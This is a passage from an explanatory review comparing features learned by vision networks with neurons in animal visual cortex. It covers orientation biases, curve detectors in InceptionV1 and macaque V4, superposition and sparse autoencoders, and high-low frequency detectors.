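Here $f_i(\theta)$ is the average response of unit $i$ to images at angle $\theta$, $f_i'(\theta)$ is how quickly that average changes with the angle, and $v_i(\theta)$ is the variance of the response among images at the same angle. Suppose a unit's average response rises from 10 to 14 over 4 degrees, with a variance of 4. Its slope is 1 per degree and its Fisher information is 0.25. The slope is zero at the unit's preferred angle, so the unit provides no information about small tilts there. Henderson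 and Serences added up the Fisher information of all the units in a layer.

In the networks trained on upright photographs, the middle and deep layers were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal. In the other networks, the peaks in sensitivity shifted by about 22.5 or 45 degrees, to the orientations most common in training. The preferred angles of individual units shifted in the same way, and the most narrowly tuned units again preferred common orientations. Networks with random weights had only a weak bias towards vertical and horizontal.

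The match with people is imperfect. People usually have a single peak in sensitivity, but the deep layers had two, about 5 degrees to either side of the common orientation, with a dip between them. The dip arises because so many narrowly tuned units prefer exactly the common orientation. Henderson and Serences suggest that detecting common orientations may be more useful for naming objects than measuring them precisely. The first few layers showed little or no bias with these test images, but many first-layer units preferred vertical and horizontal when tested with fine gratings. The apparent growth of the bias with depth may therefore depend on the test.

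Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found that the training images were only part of the cause. VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer were all more sensitive near vertical and horizontal. When the researchers retrained convolutional networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, sensitivity increased at oblique angles, but part of the old preference remained. One source of it was pooling, which merges the outputs from neighbouring positions. If the merged regions overlap on a square grid, as in AlexNet, the network becomes more sensitive to vertical and horizontal even without training.

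Colour is a cleaner test of the effect of the training images, because hue doesn't depend on the pixel grid. Benjamin and colleagues shifted every hue in ImageNet by 90 degrees around the colour wheel and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. The hues to which the network was most sensitive shifted correspondingly.

Mice show a small parallel. In *Mice use robust and common strategies to discriminate natural scenes*, mice learned to tell photographs apart, and information at some orientations predicted their choices better than information at others. When four new mice learned the same photographs rotated by 90 degrees, the most predictive orientations also shifted by about 90 degrees. However, the experiment measured which information the mice used, and the tuning of their V1 neurons may not have changed.

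### Why common orientations come first

Efficient coding attributes the bias to a shortage of neurons or energy, but these networks have more units than they need and no internal noise. Benjamin and colleagues propose that the training procedure alone can produce the bias, because gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, learns common features sooner than rare ones.

A single layer that has to reproduce its input shows why. The perfect solution copies every pattern equally well, so nothing in the task favours one pattern over another. Let $v$ be the variance of a pattern in the training images, which is larger if the pattern is common or strong, and let $w$ be the fraction of it that the layer reproduces. Starting from $w=0$, gradient descent on the squared error gives

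$$\frac{dw}{dt}=v\,(1-w),\qquad w(t)=1-e^{-vt}$$

At $t=0.5$, the layer reproduces 86 per cent of a pattern with variance 4 but only 39 per cent of one with variance 1. By $t=5$, it reproduces more than 99 per cent of both. The difference in sensitivity is large when training stops early but disappears with enough training.

Common features might also be more useful for the task, so Benjamin and colleagues separated the effect of frequency from that of usefulness. They trained a small nonlinear network to sort gratings into 60 bins by angle and made some angles more common than others. They then deleted some of the labels for the common angles, so that the training set as a whole contained equal information about every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles. However, it did not learn features that gave no information about the labels, even common ones.

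If part of the bias is unfinished learning, it should shrink as training goes on. In the networks that Henderson and Serences trained on upright images, the overall bias was generally largest after 100,000 of 400,000 steps and then declined. This supports the idea only weakly, because early in training some peaks were as much as 15 degrees from vertical and horizontal, partly outside the range their measure covered. The mathematics is also exact only for linear networks.

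Ligeralde found a similar order in sparse coding, where filters for coarse patterns settle before filters for fine ones. On artificial data with equal power at every frequency, all the filters settled at the same rate. So the order in which filters settle also depends on the images, even when the learning rule stays the same.

### Kittens that saw only stripes

Researchers ran a more extreme version of this experiment on animals long before anyone rotated the images in ImageNet. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper kept kittens in the dark except for several hours a day inside a cylinder with either vertical or horizontal stripes. They later found no neurons in the kittens' visual cortex that preferred the orientation at right angles to the stripes. In the same year Helmut Hirsch and Nico Spinelli gave kittens goggles that showed vertical lines to one eye and horizontal lines to the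 other. Neurons with elongated receptive fields mostly preferred the orientation shown to the eye they responded to.

Other laboratories did not always get the same result. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* reviews early recordings, some of which found no neurons that preferred the unseen orientation, while others found no effect. In 1975 Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated both experiments with precautions against bias in how they chose and judged neurons. They confirmed the effect of the goggles but could not reproduce the effect of the striped cylinder. Neighbouring neurons in a cat's cortex prefer similar angles, so a short row of recordings can easily miss some angles. A kitten in a cylinder can also tilt its head and change the angle of the stripes it sees, whereas goggles move with the head.

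Optical imaging later settled much of the dispute. Frank Sengpiel and colleagues found that the area of cortex preferring the experienced orientation grew by roughly 60 per cent, a substantial increase that still left much of the cortex preferring other orientations. Stronger restriction has a stronger effect. *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* describes kittens that wore goggles from about three weeks of age, with lenses that let through little except vertical detail. Two weeks later, in the illustrated example, 69 per cent of the mapped surface preferred angles within 22.5 degrees of vertical. That range covers a quarter of all orientations, so it would take up 25 per cent of an even map.

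Age also matters. Tanaka, Tani and colleagues (2009), in *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, found that two weeks of goggles enlarged the share of the experienced orientation if they began 16 to 30 days after birth, but made it smaller than normal if they began after day 50. Gradient descent towards common features doesn't predict this reversal, so the kitten's cortex must be doing something that the networks are not.

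### Tuning without visual experience

Unlike networks trained from random weights, kittens raised in striped cylinders start with some organisation in their visual cortex. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that ferrets have a rough orientation map before their eyes open, and that spontaneous activity in the cortex partly predicts the adult map. Animals raised in the dark also have orientation maps, though weakly tuned ones. When researchers rerouted the nerve fibres from a developing animal's retina to its auditory pathway, patches of orientation-tuned neurons formed in the auditory cortex, apparently organised by activity from the retina.

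That activity need not come from pictures. Ligeralde first trained networks only on recordings of the spontaneous waves in the developing retina. The networks then did considerably better at recognising an object in a new position, and slightly better at classifying photographs.

The preference for vertical and horizontal lines can also exist before visual experience. In young ferrets it weakens after the eyes open, and animals raised in the dark have a stronger preference than animals with normal experience. Zhao and colleagues conclude that experience moderates a built-in bias instead of creating it. Henderson and Serences cite contrary evidence from macaques, in which the surplus of neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal lines grows with age. They also note that cats raised seeing only diagonal lines keep some neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal ones.

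A built-in bias could still come from natural scenes, if evolution adapted the wiring to them, or it could be a by-product of anatomy. The rotated networks show that experience is enough to produce the bias in a network, but they don't show how much of the bias animals acquire from experience.

### Blurred and colourless images first

Newborns' vision is blurry and nearly colourless, and both sharpness and colour improve over the following months. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025), Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues at MIT tested whether this sequence affects which features form. They trained a modified AlexNet on blurred, grey photographs for 100 passes through ImageNet, then on sharp colour ones for another 100. They trained a comparison network on sharp colour photographs for all 200 passes.

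The title refers to two pathways from the eye to the cortex. Magnocellular neurons have large receptive fields and respond little to colour, while parvocellular neurons have smaller fields and mostly do respond to colour. When the network was trained on blurred images first, many of its first-layer filters became coarse and colourless, like magnocellular neurons, and stayed that way through 100 passes over sharp colour images. The comparison network had no such group. The other filters varied and resembled parvocellular neurons only loosely. Starting with blurred images also made the network rely more on an object's shape and less on its texture.

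The result held in all five network settings, including one with AlexNet's original filter size, and when the sharp colour stage lasted twice as long. But Vogelsang and colleagues did not train a network on sharp images first and blurred ones afterwards, or on a mixture throughout. The coarse filters may therefore come from seeing blurred images at any point in training, rather than from seeing them first.

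It is also doubtful that the pathways arise this way in animals, because they already differ at the retina's output. The efficient coding theory of Ocko and colleagues predicts a similar division there without any developmental sequence. Vogelsang and colleagues accept that some of the organisation may be innate, but they cite children who gained sight late, after cataract surgery, and so skipped much of the blurry stage. These children have trouble with faces and other tasks that require combining information over a large area, as the model would predict, though years of blindness could have caused this in other ways.

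### Training without photographs

Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, trained networks entirely on artificial images instead of rotated or blurred photographs. None of the images came from a model fitted to photographs. Some were noise with selected statistics. Others were "dead leaves" (random overlapping shapes that fill the picture) or the output of an image generator with random weights.

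Such images have no object names to learn, so the networks used contrastive learning. This trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image, such as two crops, and different outputs for different images. Baradad and colleagues then froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs, using labelled photographs. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet for a larger network, ResNet-50.

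| Images used to train the features | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4 |
| Dead leaves with varied shapes | 20.0 |
| Fractals | 23.9 |
| Noise with natural-looking spectrum, colours and wavelet statistics | 35.3 |
| Random generator adjusted to produce oriented structures | 38.1 |
| Mixture of four artificial sets | 40.1 |
| Places photographs | 55.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5 |

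The wavelet statistics in the fourth row describe how often small striped filters respond strongly. Noise that matches only the spectrum of natural images does not reproduce these statistics. Networks trained on images with colours similar to those of photographs tended to be more accurate. The spectrum mattered less, as long as it fell off with frequency at roughly the natural rate. Variety mattered more than realism. Scenes from computer games look natural but cover a narrow range of content, and they made poor training sets. These are correlations across a few image sets that differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show that any one statistic is essential.

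Later work improved the artificial images. *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training* (2025) introduces "neural fractals", which gave the best results of the synthetic sets it compared. *Scaling Backwards* (2024) describes a set of 1,000 fractal images that can replace a million in the first stage of training, and reports that on some tasks networks first trained on fractals do about as well as those first trained on ImageNet or Places. In such tests, the whole network usually continues training on real photographs. When Baradad and colleagues instead froze the features, fractals did far worse than photographs. Fractals seem to give a network a good starting point but not the finished features.

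Networks trained without large sets of real photographs fall short mostly in their later layers. In 2020 Yuki Asano, Christian Rupprecht and Andrea Vedaldi showed that a network can learn its first few layers about as well from one heavily altered photograph as from millions of labelled ones, but that its deeper layers remain worse. Baradad and colleagues found that training on real photographs helped mainly in tasks with everyday pictures. Artificial images worked about as well for tasks such as judging distances or classifying medical images. The Places network, which was also trained on real photographs, scored 12 points below the one trained on ImageNet, so part of the gap is due to subject matter rather than realism.

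### Oriented filters and their preferred angles

It is less surprising that noise can train useful early layers in light of a proof by Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*. They consider contrastive learning in which the two versions of an image differ by a shift, a change in brightness or contrast, or a blur. They assume that the images are large and that their statistics are the same at every position. An optimal output is then

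$$y_i=\frac{|X(k_i)|^2}{g(k_i)}$$

followed by a rescaling of all the outputs together. $X(k_i)$ gives the strength and phase of one wave in the image, and $g(k_i)$ is the average power of that wave across the whole collection. Shifting an image changes only the phases of its waves, so $|X(k_i)|^2$ stays the same. Dividing by the average power stops the strongest waves from dominating the comparison between different images.

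A convolutional network can calculate this with striped filters in its first layer, followed by squaring and averaging over the whole image. Stripes have an angle, so oriented filters are optimal here whether the images are photographs, fractals or plain noise. Simple networks trained on different image sets also learned oriented filters. But the proof depends on the task and on a design that averages over all positions. The striped filters also fill the whole patch, unlike the localised ones that sparse coding and ICA learn from images with edges.

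With these basic alterations, any set of waves works equally well. When the alterations also include noise and more general kinds of blur, the optimal filters are still waves, but the power spectrum of the images determines which waves the network should use. A collection of images with more power at vertical and horizontal orientations can therefore favour filters at those angles, although oriented filters would be optimal even without the extra power.

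The experiments show the same separation between having oriented units and which angles those units prefer. Networks trained on photographs rotated by 45 degrees still have oriented units, but the units prefer different angles. Kittens in goggles keep sharply tuned neurons while their orientation map shifts towards vertical. Baradad and colleagues' most extreme case was a set of "dead leaves" images made only of upright squares, which produced features that responded only to vertical and horizontal structure.

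Oriented filters are still candidates for a fundamental feature of vision, because they form under many kinds of input, including neural activity that occurs before an animal can see. The surplus of filters for vertical and horizontal lines is a much weaker candidate. It depends on the images, and also on the pixel grid in networks and innate wiring in animals. It may still be common wherever gravity makes trees grow upright and water lie flat. Training networks on photographs rotated by random angles would test this directly. The networks should keep their oriented filters but lose the preference for vertical and horizontal, except for the part that comes from the pixel grid.

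## Curve detectors in networks and in monkey cortex

A single striped filter can detect an edge, but a curve changes direction along its length, so a curve detector has to combine the outputs of many simpler detectors. Sparse coding of small image patches explains the edge filters but not the curve detectors. Curves are therefore a good test of whether universality holds beyond the features that nearly everyone accepts as universal. Researchers have studied the curve detectors of one network in unusual detail, and some neurons midway along the monkey's visual pathway also respond to curved outlines.

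### The curve family in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014. After its first three convolutional layers, each layer has several branches that apply filters of different sizes in parallel. Olah and colleagues focused on ten curve detectors in an early layer called mixed3b. These units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. The network's input images are 224 pixels wide, so a full circle of that radius would span slightly more than half their width.

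The units all prefer the same curve, but each at a different angle. The family has to cover all 360 degrees because a curve, unlike a straight line, looks different after half a turn. The units also prefer different colours on the two sides of the curve, and respond slightly more when short lines stick out from it at right angles. Olah and colleagues' definition of a curve detector excludes units that use curves to detect something else, such as circles or spirals.

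### Seven arguments that the units detect curves

The photographs that excite a unit most can be misleading. For one of the curve detectors many of them showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Olah and colleagues therefore offered seven arguments, four of them about how the units respond to images:

- When they adjusted the pixels of an image to raise a unit's output, the result reliably contained curves.
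- The ImageNet photographs that excited a unit strongly contained curves at the expected angle. In moderately exciting ones, the curves were less perfect or slightly off that angle.
- When they drew curves artificially, each unit responded only near its preferred angle. Straight lines and sharp corners did not excite it strongly.
- When they rotated a photograph that excited one unit, its response faded and the unit with the next preferred angle took over.

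As a stricter check, one researcher sorted more than 800 of the photographs by hand without seeing how the unit had responded. Strong responses almost always came from curves, but weak responses were far more common and harder to interpret. When responses were weighted by strength, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's activity. Some of the remainder came from faint curves that the researcher had missed.

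The other three arguments come from the network's weights. A curve detector in mixed3b gets its main input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. The weights between one simpler curve detector and one in mixed3b form a 5-by-5 grid. If both units prefer the same angle, the positive weights trace the curve, so the mixed3b unit responds most when every point along the curve has a short piece of curve running in the right direction. If they prefer opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. The network has learned roughly the same grid, rotated, for each of the other preferred angles.

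As one would expect, later units combine the curve detectors into detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network and set its weights by hand, following the method they had found in InceptionV1. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones do, over a range of radii and angles, but they handled colour and texture less well. A badly mistaken account of the circuit is unlikely to have produced a working copy. The copy shows that this circuit is enough to detect curves, but other networks could detect them in another way.

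### Curve detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four networks trained on ImageNet: InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. In the last three, they relied on looking at individual units. They did not run all seven tests on each network or show that the same pattern of weights builds its curve detectors.

The preference for short lines sticking out of the curve also appears in other networks, including ones trained on the Places dataset. Nobody knows what purpose it serves. Researchers synthesised images to excite a neuron in macaque V4, and one of the images it responded to most strongly showed a round shape with lines projecting outwards. A quirk shared by networks and monkeys would be better evidence of a deep similarity than a shared ability, but one neuron is weak evidence. The networks could also have learned this preference from images of spoked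 wheels, clock faces and fur.

### Neurons tuned to curves in V4

Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, recorded from single neurons in two macaques while the animals kept their eyes on a small spot. They flashed 366 simple closed shapes, such as crescents, teardrops and stars, in each neuron's receptive field. Every neuron responded to many different shapes, but for most neurons, the shapes that evoked the strongest responses had a similar piece of outline in the same place, such as a sharp point at the bottom left.

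To describe this tuning, Pasupathy and Connor divided each outline into four to eight pieces. They gave each piece $p$ a curvature $c_p$ and an angular position $a_p$ around the centre of the shape. Curvature ran from −1 for a sharp inward corner through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp outward corner. The predicted response depends on whichever piece comes closest to the neuron's preference:

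$$r=k\,\max_p\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_p-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}-\frac{(a_p-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ are the neuron's preferred curvature and position, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ are its tolerances for other values, and $k$ is its maximum response. One neuron preferred a curvature of 1.0 at 229.6 degrees, which is at the bottom left, with tolerances of 0.42 and 26.7 degrees. The formula predicts 99 per cent of the neuron's maximum response for a sharp point at 225 degrees, 83 per cent for a blunter point there with a curvature of 0.75, and only 18 per cent for a sharp point at 180 degrees, directly to the left.

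For this neuron, the predicted and actual responses had a correlation of 0.70. The median for all 109 neurons was 0.46, and it rose to 0.57 when the formula also included the curvature of the neighbouring pieces. Formulas based on the angles of straight edges did much worse. Pasupathy and Connor also moved shapes around the receptive fields of 33 neurons. The overall response changed with position, but the shape with the preferred piece of outline always produced the strongest response.

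However, they isolated 409 neurons but further studied only 222, which had responded to curves, angles, ellipses or stars in preliminary tests. They often skipped neurons that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar. The results therefore show how neurons that respond to such shapes behave, but not how common they are in V4.

In a second study, *Population coding of shape in area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2002) used the responses of the same number of neurons to reconstruct approximate outlines of the shapes the monkeys had seen. They had to assume that each neuron had seven counterparts with the same curvature tuning at other positions. They also cautioned that curvature and position are a convenient way to describe the tuning but not necessarily the only one.

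These neurons resemble the curve detectors of InceptionV1 only loosely. Many preferred sharp outward points, which do not strongly excite the curve detectors. They were also sensitive to a curve's position relative to the object's centre. V4 neurons are also tuned to the angle and sharpness of single curves and corners shown alone (Pasupathy, 2006), which is a closer parallel.

Some of these neurons also cluster together in V4. In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, Tang, Song and colleagues (2020) found patches less than a millimetre across whose neurons preferred curved contours to straight ones. These patches tended to be separate from those for straight orientations. Within the curvature patches, neurons that preferred circles or curves at particular angles formed smaller clusters, though neighbouring neurons still differed considerably in the shapes they preferred.

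### The same shapes for AlexNet and monkeys

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) treated the units of AlexNet, a network trained only on photographs, like neurons in a recording experiment. They showed the network 362 shapes from the monkey experiments, drawn in white on black, and examined 22,096 units.

Each unit received two scores. One was the correlation between its responses and the best-fitting version of the curvature formula. The other measured shift tolerance, meaning how well its relative responses to the shapes stayed the same when the shapes moved to another part of its receptive field. A perfect match would score 1.

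The trained units' curvature scores covered almost the whole range found in V4. The median was somewhat higher in most layers than in V4, but neurons, unlike network units, are noisy. After a correction for noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had median shift tolerances close to or above the V4 median. The best unit overall scored 0.77 for curvature and 0.91 for shift tolerance. The highest scores in V4 were 0.80 and 0.97, though they came from two different sets of neurons.

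In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, about 14 per cent of units scored above 0.5 for curvature, but none scored as high as the top units in the trained network or the top neurons in V4. Shift tolerance fell even more than curvature scores did, even though convolution and pooling are supposed to help a network tolerate shifts. The architecture alone therefore doesn't explain the match between the trained network and V4.

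For each of the 109 V4 neurons, Pospisil and colleagues also looked for the AlexNet unit that matched it best. The unit predicted the responses of 53 neurons better than the curvature formula did, and the formula was better for the other 56. For most neurons, the unit and the formula explained largely the same part of the response.

The monkeys had never seen most of the things in ImageNet, so shared images probably don't explain the similarity. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that regularities in the outlines of objects are common to many kinds of image and useful for many tasks. The task may still matter a great deal. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared 23 networks trained on different tasks. Those trained to classify what a picture shows predicted responses in V4 best, while the choice of task made less difference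 for V1. Features in the middle of the visual system may therefore depend more on the task than early features do.

### Alike on the test shapes, different on photographs

Two units can respond the same way to every image in a test and still detect different things. Pospisil and colleagues checked for this by finding the photographs that activated the best-scoring units most strongly. The table gives some examples.

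| AlexNet layer | Curvature score | Shift tolerance | What excites the unit in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Lines at one angle |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.79 | Lower edges of light objects, often dog paws |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.77 | Vehicle wheels |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.89 | Upward points, such as wolf ears and steeples |
| 8 (output) | 0.73 | 0.91 | Red wolves |
| 8 (output) | 0.72 | 0.93 | Ping-pong balls |

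By these two scores, the output unit for "red wolf" looks much like a good V4 neuron. Pointed ears probably help activate it, but so do other properties of wolves. For the ten best-scoring units in the output layer, the strongest response to a photograph was on average more than eight times the strongest response to a shape. In layers 2 to 4 the ratio was about two. Pospisil and colleagues consider the units in layers 3 to 5 the best models of curvature tuning in V4, because many of them also responded to the outlines of objects in photographs.

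Simple arithmetic shows how much room the scores leave for differences. Suppose that a unit and a neuron have the same best-fitting curvature formula, and that their responses correlate with it at $r_1$ and $r_2$. The correlation between the unit and the neuron can then be as low as

$$r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With $r_1=0.77$ and $r_2=0.76$, both near the top of the range, the minimum correlation is 0.17. If both are 0.46, the median in the original V4 study, the minimum is −0.58, so the two could tend to respond in opposite ways. Real pairs are probably more strongly correlated than this, but a good fit to the same formula doesn't guarantee it.

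Models of V4 have the same problem. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* compares two models of how the brain combines edges into shapes. One does so directly, and the other has an intermediate stage for curvature. On the shapes used to fit them, their median correlations with V4 neurons were 0.72 and 0.71. On new shapes, the model with the curvature stage did only slightly better, at 0.60 compared with 0.57. Yet units in the direct model are insensitive to a shape's position in the receptive field, unlike V4 neurons.

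Most of these comparisons focus on what excites a neuron. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues also looked for what suppresses it in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026). They recorded from V1 and V4 in macaques and trained digital twins, which predicted the responses of 205 V4 neurons well enough for further study. They then searched 1.2 million photographs for the ones that would most excite or suppress each neuron.

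Of the 205 neurons, 168 responded in a graded way to many images instead of staying quiet for most of them. One kind of feature, such as a particular arrangement of contours, textures or colours, excited these neurons, and another suppressed them below their resting activity. Recordings supported the predictions, since the test photographs with the lowest predicted responses tended to suppress these neurons when the monkeys saw them. However, the digital twins modelled only about half of the recorded V4 neurons well, so the share of neurons with graded responses in V4 as a whole could be different.

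Karantzas and colleagues also found neurons with similar exciting features but different suppressing ones. Measuring only strong responses would not distinguish these neurons. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 have something like a suppressing feature, because a curve at the opposite angle drives their summed input far below zero. But the network replaces negative sums with zero, so later layers can't distinguish an opposite curve from a blank wall using that unit alone. A V4 neuron with resting activity can signal the difference.

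### Superposition

The comparisons so far have treated each unit as one feature, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A likely cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by representing each feature with a combination of units instead of a single unit.

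Two units can represent three features in this way if their outputs can be positive or negative. Give the features the directions

$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later layer can read each feature by multiplying the two outputs by the numbers in that feature's direction, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the totals are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present together, both at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so both features appear at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs.

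The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with the number of units, so a large layer could represent many more features than it has units. A catalogue of its units would then miss most of those features. Two networks could also represent the same features in different combinations of units, and someone comparing single units would wrongly conclude that the networks had little in common.

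### The missing curve detectors

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations $x$ of a layer as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The non-negative numbers $f_i(x)$ give the strength of each feature, and $b$ is a constant. As in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty, which here is on the total strength of the features. Unlike sparse coding, the autoencoder calculates the strengths in a single step instead of searching for them.

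In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network. For the mixed3b layer, Gorton used only the branch with 5-by-5 filters, where most of the known curve detectors are. This branch has 96 units, and the autoencoder had eight times as many features.

The ten known curve detector units miss some angles. Gorton tested the learned features with the same kind of drawn curves as before. Some closely matched the known curve detectors, and others detected curves at several of the missing angles. The network therefore did represent curves at these angles, but in combinations of units.

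The autoencoder also split up units with mixed responses. It split one unit in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Another unit responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it into a detector for each curve and, unexpectedly, a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the third feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger.

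Gorton presented these results as examples, not as a systematic survey. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together, no feature belonged entirely to the 5-by-5 branch. The most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weights there, though many of the most concentrated features were curve detectors. An autoencoder limited to one branch therefore misses some features. Features may also span layers, since *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes examples of superposition across layers.

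### How many curve detectors there are

A catalogue of units lists ten curve detectors in mixed3b, and an autoencoder gives more. The number depends on the size of the autoencoder, the strength of its penalty and the units it receives. The penalty can also create features. Suppose that a layer represents two curves by perpendicular directions of length 1, and that an image contains both at strength 1. Describing them separately takes a total strength of 2, while a single feature of length 1 that points halfway between the two directions can describe the pair with a strength of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. Because the penalty grows with total strength, an autoencoder with spare features can reduce it by adding one for the pair if the pair is common enough, even though the layer represents only the two curves.

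The exact number of curve detectors may not matter much. The angle of a curve varies continuously and detectors sample it at intervals, so a network with ten curve detectors and one with twenty could represent the same range of curves. Universality is more plausible for the whole family of curve detectors than for each detector. This fits poorly with the idea of a periodic table of visual features, since chemical elements are separate kinds with nothing in between.

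It is more worrying if the method finds different kinds of feature each time. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported on sparse autoencoders that were trained on the same activations of the language model Llama 3 8B and differed only in their random starting weights. In one comparison, the autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Thomas Fel and colleagues found in the same year that autoencoders for vision models are also unstable, and that similar training images can produce quite different sets of features. They made the results more stable by requiring each feature's direction to be a weighted average of activations from real images. The instability casts doubt on features known only from one autoencoder, but not much on the curve detectors, which researchers had already tested in several other ways.

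Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues compared vision models by training one sparse autoencoder on several of them at once. The autoencoder receives one model's activations and has to reconstruct the activations of all the models. They found shared features ranging from colours and textures to parts of objects. However, this training rewards shared features, so it is better at finding them than at showing how much of each model they make up. Training a separate autoencoder on each model would avoid this bias, but the instability of these autoencoders could make two similar models look different. A fair test would compare how well autoencoders trained on two different models agree with how well two autoencoders trained on the same model agree.

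## High-low frequency detectors, described in networks and then sought in mice

Neuroscientists had described curve-tuned neurons in V4 long before anyone studied InceptionV1's curve detectors, so researchers looking inside the network already had that feature in mind. They had not expected high-low frequency detectors, which they found in networks first. The test to which Olah and colleagues gave the most weight was finding a feature in an animal after it had been described in networks, and a 2026 study of mice may provide an example.

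### Fine texture on one side, smoothness on the other

A high-low frequency detector responds when one side of its receptive field contains fine texture and the other side contains a smooth or slowly varying pattern. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found 15 such units in mixed3a, the layer of InceptionV1 just before the one with the well-studied curve detectors.

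Many of the photographs that excite these units show a textured object, such as the mesh of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head, in front of a blurred background. But the units also respond to brushed metal next to the shiny screen of a music player, and to the text of a watermark, where no object ends. They detect a change in texture, which often but not always marks the boundary of an object.

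Schubert and colleagues checked this with artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the angle of the border and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle. The researchers also synthesised a varied set of images that all excited one unit. Every image contained the difference in frequency, which suggests that the unit has no second, unrelated trigger. The mouse study later used a similar technique on real neurons.

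### How the network builds and uses the detectors

All the detectors get their main input from the same two groups of units. One group responds to fine texture and the other to coarse patterns, and neither is very sensitive to angle. The angle of a detector comes from where it applies positive and negative weights to each group. A simplified detector for fine texture on the left would be

$$y=\max\big(0,\;F_{\text{left}}-F_{\text{right}}+C_{\text{right}}-C_{\text{left}}\big)$$

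where $F$ is the output of the fine-texture units on each side and $C$ that of the coarse-pattern units. With grass on the left and a blurred wall on the right, $F_{\text{left}}$ and $C_{\text{right}}$ might both be 1 and the others 0, so $y=2$. If grass fills both sides, the terms cancel and $y=0$. If the grass is on the right instead, the sum is −2 and the unit stays silent.

Schubert and colleagues found the two groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of weights with a few simpler patterns. To trace connections across several steps, they ignored the fact that the network replaces negative totals with zero, so the recovered weights are approximate. But when they tested the groups with artificial textures, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, as expected.

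In the next layer, the detectors mostly help to find boundaries. Eight of the 20 units there with the strongest connections to them help detect boundaries of some kind. One of these, a detector for vertical boundaries, gets positive input from units that respond to fine texture on the left and units that respond to it on the right, so it detects the border whichever side has the finer texture. It also uses edges, differences in colour and the ends of lines. Other units have negative weights for the detectors where an object should continue, so a change in texture there counts as evidence against that object.

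### The other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar families of detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all 29 to 33 per cent of the way through each network's layers. In AlexNet, a ResNet and another version of Inception, the detectors also combined a high-frequency and a low-frequency component with nearly equal and opposite weights. This evidence goes further than the evidence for curve detectors because it covers the connections between units as well as the units themselves. However, it still comes from a handful of convolutional networks, almost all trained on ImageNet.

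Another possible explanation for the detectors is the kind of photographs used in training. A camera focused on a bird blurs the branches behind it, and ImageNet has many pictures like this. Scene photographs tend to have more of the view in focus, but an AlexNet trained on the Places dataset also had some candidate detectors, for three directions. Schubert and colleagues thought one could create an artificial dataset that wouldn't produce the detectors. They expected to find them with most practical datasets, which is a weaker claim than saying that every visual system needs them.

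### From recordings to a digital twin and back

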